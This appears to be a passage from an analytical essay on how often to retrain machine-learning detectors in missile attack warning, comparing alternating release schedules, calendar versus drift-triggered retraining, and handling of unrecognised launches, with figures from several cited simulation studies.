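If usable data on a new missile arrive just before the cut-off, the detector learns the type six months later. If they arrive just after it, the detector learns the type 30 months later. With T for the months between releases and L for the months between cut-off and release, the average is:

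average time unknown = T/2 + L = 12 + 6 = 18 months

If engineers release both detectors on the same day, neither detector in use will have been trained on the missile for those 18 months. They could instead alternate, releasing an infrared detector one year and a radar detector the next. The next cut-off for either detector would then be six months away on average. The first detector trained on the missile would be released after 12 months on average, and the second after 24.

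| | Released together | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| Average time neither detector knows the missile | 18 months | 12 months |
| Average time until both know it | 18 months | 24 months |
| Longest time neither knows it | 30 months | 18 months |

Alternating releases therefore help if one sensor's alarm is enough and hurt if both sensors must agree. How much depends on how badly a stale detector performs. With the miss rates used earlier, 30 percent for a stale detector and 1 percent for a current one, alternation lowers the average miss rate over the missile's first 30 months from 5.4 to 3.7 percent if one alarm is enough, and raises it from 31.4 to 33.1 percent if both sensors must agree. On these figures alternation is a good trade, particularly for American officers, who can act on one sensor. If a stale detector missed every missile of the new type, the gain and loss would be equal,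 because the first alarm would become possible six months sooner and confirmation six months later.

An adversary who knew the release dates could introduce a missile just after a cut-off. Alternation limits this advantage, because one detector trained on the missile would be in service within 18 months instead of 30. Alternation makes no difference when the missile's signature is new on only one sensor. For example, the infrared detector would go an average of 18 months without training on a new booster that flies an ordinary ballistic path, under either arrangement.

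Alternation also means that engineers never change both sensors at once. If a faulty labelling tool spoiled one release, the other detector would already have been in service for a year without that fault. During the trial, operators could run the new detector silently beside the version it was to replace and compare it with the other sensor, whose behaviour they already knew.

Under the formula, each month cut from testing lowers the average twice as much as a month cut from the interval between releases, without adding any releases. Cutting the testing period from six months to three would bring the average down from 18 months to 15. To get the same result from more frequent releases, engineers would have to release every 18 months instead of every 24.

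Planning releases too close together can also cause some to be skipped. *When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) simulated a system that cannot start a new retraining until the last one is in service. When each retraining took slightly longer than the planned interval, the system skipped every other one. If approval took seven months and only one version of a detector could be in approval at a time, a plan to release a new version every six months would produce one every 12 months.

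### Retraining by the calendar or on evidence

Engineers could retrain on fixed dates or wait for evidence that a detector has become outdated. Dasari compared these approaches in 3,933 simulated runs, each with a limited number of retrainings. The main test used artificial data whose pattern changed halfway through. The table shows accuracy after the change for a model that stays fixed between retrainings, as a certified detector would.

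| When the model retrains | Sudden change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On fixed dates | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| After a statistical drift alarm | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Retraining on fixed dates worked best unless the pattern kept switching back and forth, and even then the other methods' advantage was not statistically reliable. The error threshold triggered most of its retrainings in response to random fluctuations, before anything had changed. The drift alarm, which looks for a statistically clear change in the error rate, often missed gradual change.

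Dasari also found that the choice hardly mattered if the model kept learning from every new example. Warning software could not easily learn this way, because each example would change a detector that officers had already approved.

Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) came to nearly the opposite conclusion in *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*. They simulated an aircraft that steers along a runway by camera, and compared scheduled maintenance with repairs made only after an alarm. When maintenance was as frequent as the changes in conditions, the aircraft crashed an average of 5.6 times per 1,000 runs, compared with no crashes when repairs followed alarms. Doubling the frequency of maintenance made steering more accurate than repairing after alarms did, but there were still 3.8 crashes per 1,000 runs, because a change soon after one service could cause a crash before the next.

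Differences between the two simulations probably explain this. Hindy and colleagues put no limit on the number of repairs and describe no wait for approval, while retrainings in Dasari's simulation were scarce and took time. Approvals in attack warning are scarce and slow, like the retrainings in Dasari's simulation, but an error can be catastrophic, as in the runway test.

*Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) reports a test, with success criteria fixed in advance, in which a monitoring system failed to beat periodic retraining. But when nothing had changed, the monitoring system never retrained, while the periodic one retrained three times. Avoiding unnecessary retraining is a benefit where each retraining can introduce a new fault, so someone might still prefer to retrain only on evidence of change.

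Research on retraining costs tries to weigh that benefit directly. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, found that drift alarms call for retraining far too often when retraining is expensive. They also derived an upper limit on the number of worthwhile retrainings, r, over T periods:

r ≤ T − √(α/L)

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. L is the most that one period's newer data can change the error rate, and is different from the L in the schedule. If α is 0.25 and L is 0.01, the limit is five retrainings over ten periods. If α/L is more than 81, retraining is never worthwhile in those ten periods.

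The Space Force could estimate some of these quantities for false alarms from thousands of events a month. For a new missile, it would have to assign a number to the harm from a missed attack and guess how much a few recordings would improve the detector. Regol and colleagues' method forecasts performance from a history of perhaps 10 to 20 past models. At one release every two years, collecting ten would take 20 years.

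*On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) offers the clearest commercial support for infrequent retraining. Retraining weekly sales forecasts once a month instead of every week cut costs by almost 75 percent without making them less accurate. But shoppers' habits change slowly, and shoppers don't try to be unpredictable, as an attacker might.

### Evidence of a new missile

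In simulations like Dasari's, retraining on a fixed date helps because recent data already contain the new pattern, but it can't teach a warning detector about a missile nobody has recorded. A foreign test launch is therefore the most natural reason to retrain. If engineers began after the first usable recording and needed six months for testing, the detector would learn the new missile type after six months, a year sooner than the average under a fixed schedule.

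An unexplained disagreement between the sensors is another reason to investigate. Suppose both sensors have a clear view of ten flights of the same type, and an up-to-date detector misses 1 percent of such flights. The chance of two or more disagreements is 1.6 percent if both detectors are up to date, but 86 percent if one is outdated and misses 30 percent. Two disagreements in ten flights would justify an investigation.

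This works only because officers keep the two detectors' results separate and someone establishes what actually flew. It also fails if both detectors miss the missile, since their results then match and suggest that nothing happened. Many foreign tests may never be visible to the northern radars, so collecting ten suitable flights could take a long time.

### Why drift alarms need many launches

A drift alarm tests whether recent data differ from older data by more than chance would explain. It can do this without anyone identifying the new missile, but it usually needs many examples.

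Luo, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction*, designed an alarm that detects changes in incoming data. A neural network receives one old example and one new one and guesses which is newer. If the data haven't changed, its guesses are no better than chance. Each correct guess multiplies a running score by about 1.46, and each wrong one multiplies it by about 0.54. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 100, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 1 percent.

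Even if every guess is right, the score needs 13 examples to reach 100. In the runway simulation, where Hindy and colleagues used the same scoring method, the alarm took about 15 to 22 examples on average. Analysts have reliable evidence of only two successful Sarmat tests.

For the alarm to sound, the new missile would also have to make up much of the data. Suppose it accounts for one launch in ten, and the network always classifies it as new but guesses at random on the rest. It would then be right 55 percent of the time. The score tends to grow only if more than about 62 percent of guesses are right, so the alarm would probably never sound.

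Alarms based on error rates have a similar weakness. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) explains that ADWIN, the drift test Dasari used, needs a number of examples that grows with the inverse square of the change in the error rate. If a detector's miss rate rises from 1 to 30 percent on a missile that makes up a tenth of launches, its overall miss rate rises by only 2.9 percentage points. Detecting that rise takes roughly 100 times as many examples as detecting the full 29-point change. *Open World Autoencoding Drift Detection with Novel Class Recognition* (2026) also treats a new class as a subtle change, particularly when it makes up as little as 5 percent of the data.

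Engineers could make a drift alarm more sensitive by lowering its threshold, but *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* (2025) points out that this also produces more false alarms. An alarm that counts errors also needs someone to find them. Dasari's simulation supplied the right answer immediately after each prediction, but if a filter discards a real missile's track, nobody may ever record the mistake.

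Wars do not solve this shortage. During a regional war, satellites may record hundreds of theatre launches, enough to set off a drift alarm quickly, but the alarm would mostly reflect short-range rockets and a busier background. Sodders reports that McCorvey's team works beside the operators during such wars and corrects problems as they arise. Those corrections could improve theatre warning without giving the software any data on a new ICBM.

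They could even hide a problem. If a test set contained 1,000 theatre missiles and two Sarmats, a detector that got both Sarmats wrong could still score 99.8 percent, so testers would have to report results for strategic missiles separately. Turner (1969), in *REMARKS ON WARNING SYSTEM SPECIFICATIONS AND STRUCTURES*, noted that an attack warning system can be tested only on a limited scale, through other countries' missile tests and planned trials.

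Drift alarms are better suited to changes in the background, because harmless events are so plentiful.

### Objects the software does not recognise

A drift alarm can prompt retraining over months, but officers need an answer about a strange object within minutes. Hindy and colleagues similarly distinguish a single dangerous anomaly, which calls for an immediate response, from a lasting change in the data, which can wait for retraining. Here, the immediate response would be to have a person review the object instead of letting the software discard it.

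Software that judges one example at a time is not yet good at recognizing unfamiliar data. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested six such methods on aerial photographs from an unfamiliar collection. When set to catch 95 percent of the unfamiliar photographs, the methods also flagged 83 to 88 percent of the familiar ones. Methods that examined groups of 16, 32 or 64 photographs generally did better as the groups grew, but the first missile of an attack would provide only one example.

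If a warning filter performed as poorly on 6,500 events a month, it would send at least 5,400 of them to people. Missile tracks may be easier to tell apart than photographs, but the rule would still have to be narrow. It could cover only tracks that match no known type and that either move like a rocket under power or start from a missile field or a submarine patrol area.

The rule must also cover cases where the operator has no time to decide. The software could pass the track on as an "unrecognised launch", so officers could compare it with radar later. Turner suggested that warning messages could have levels, with more false warnings tolerable at levels that lead to milder responses. An unrecognised launch could begin at a low level, where it would prompt a closer look but would not put the bombers on alert.

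Engineers could later use these cases for training. According to Hayes, theatre warning units already have to explain known mistyping in their daily situation reports. If strategic units did the same for unrecognised launches, one well-documented case could prompt an update without waiting for the dozen more launches a drift alarm would have needed.

### Terms both sides could accept

Because the two camps worry about different errors, they could agree to update two parts of the software on different schedules. Engineers would adjust the false-alarm threshold, which is how much evidence the software needs before it reports a missile, only in the alternating two-year releases. They would add new missile types as soon as they had usable data.

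This requires software that can add a new missile type without changing how it handles the others. One way is to keep a library of known missiles alongside the learned filter, much as the 1980 system compared new signatures with those of earlier Soviet launches. If a track matched an entry in the library, the software would keep it even if the filter would have discarded it. Adding an entry could then never make the software discard a missile it used to keep, though it could still make the software mislabel one.

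Testers would mainly need to check for extra false reports, and they have plenty of data for that. They could replay a month's 6,500 events, nearly all harmless. If the new entry matched none of the harmless events, they could be 95 percent confident that it would add false reports on fewer than about 1 in 2,200 of them. Radar could then reject many of the remaining false reports, so engineers could release the update sooner.

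The extra approvals may be few. Suppose a new strategic missile appears every two years and both detectors need an update for it. With the alternating releases, that makes two approvals a year, and each type becomes known about six months after the first usable recording. Releasing each detector every six months instead would take four approvals a year, and a new type would still remain unknown for nine months on average.

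An update based on two test flights is barely tested, as supporters of slow retraining could object. The Space Force could accept such an update with a lien that names the missile and the number of recordings used. A duty officer with two minutes to judge a report would have little use for a lien in a memorandum, so the warning display would have to show the same information beside the coverage colours. An officer who knew that the infrared detector had learned to recognise a missile from two flights would give less weight to its failure to confirm a radar report of one.
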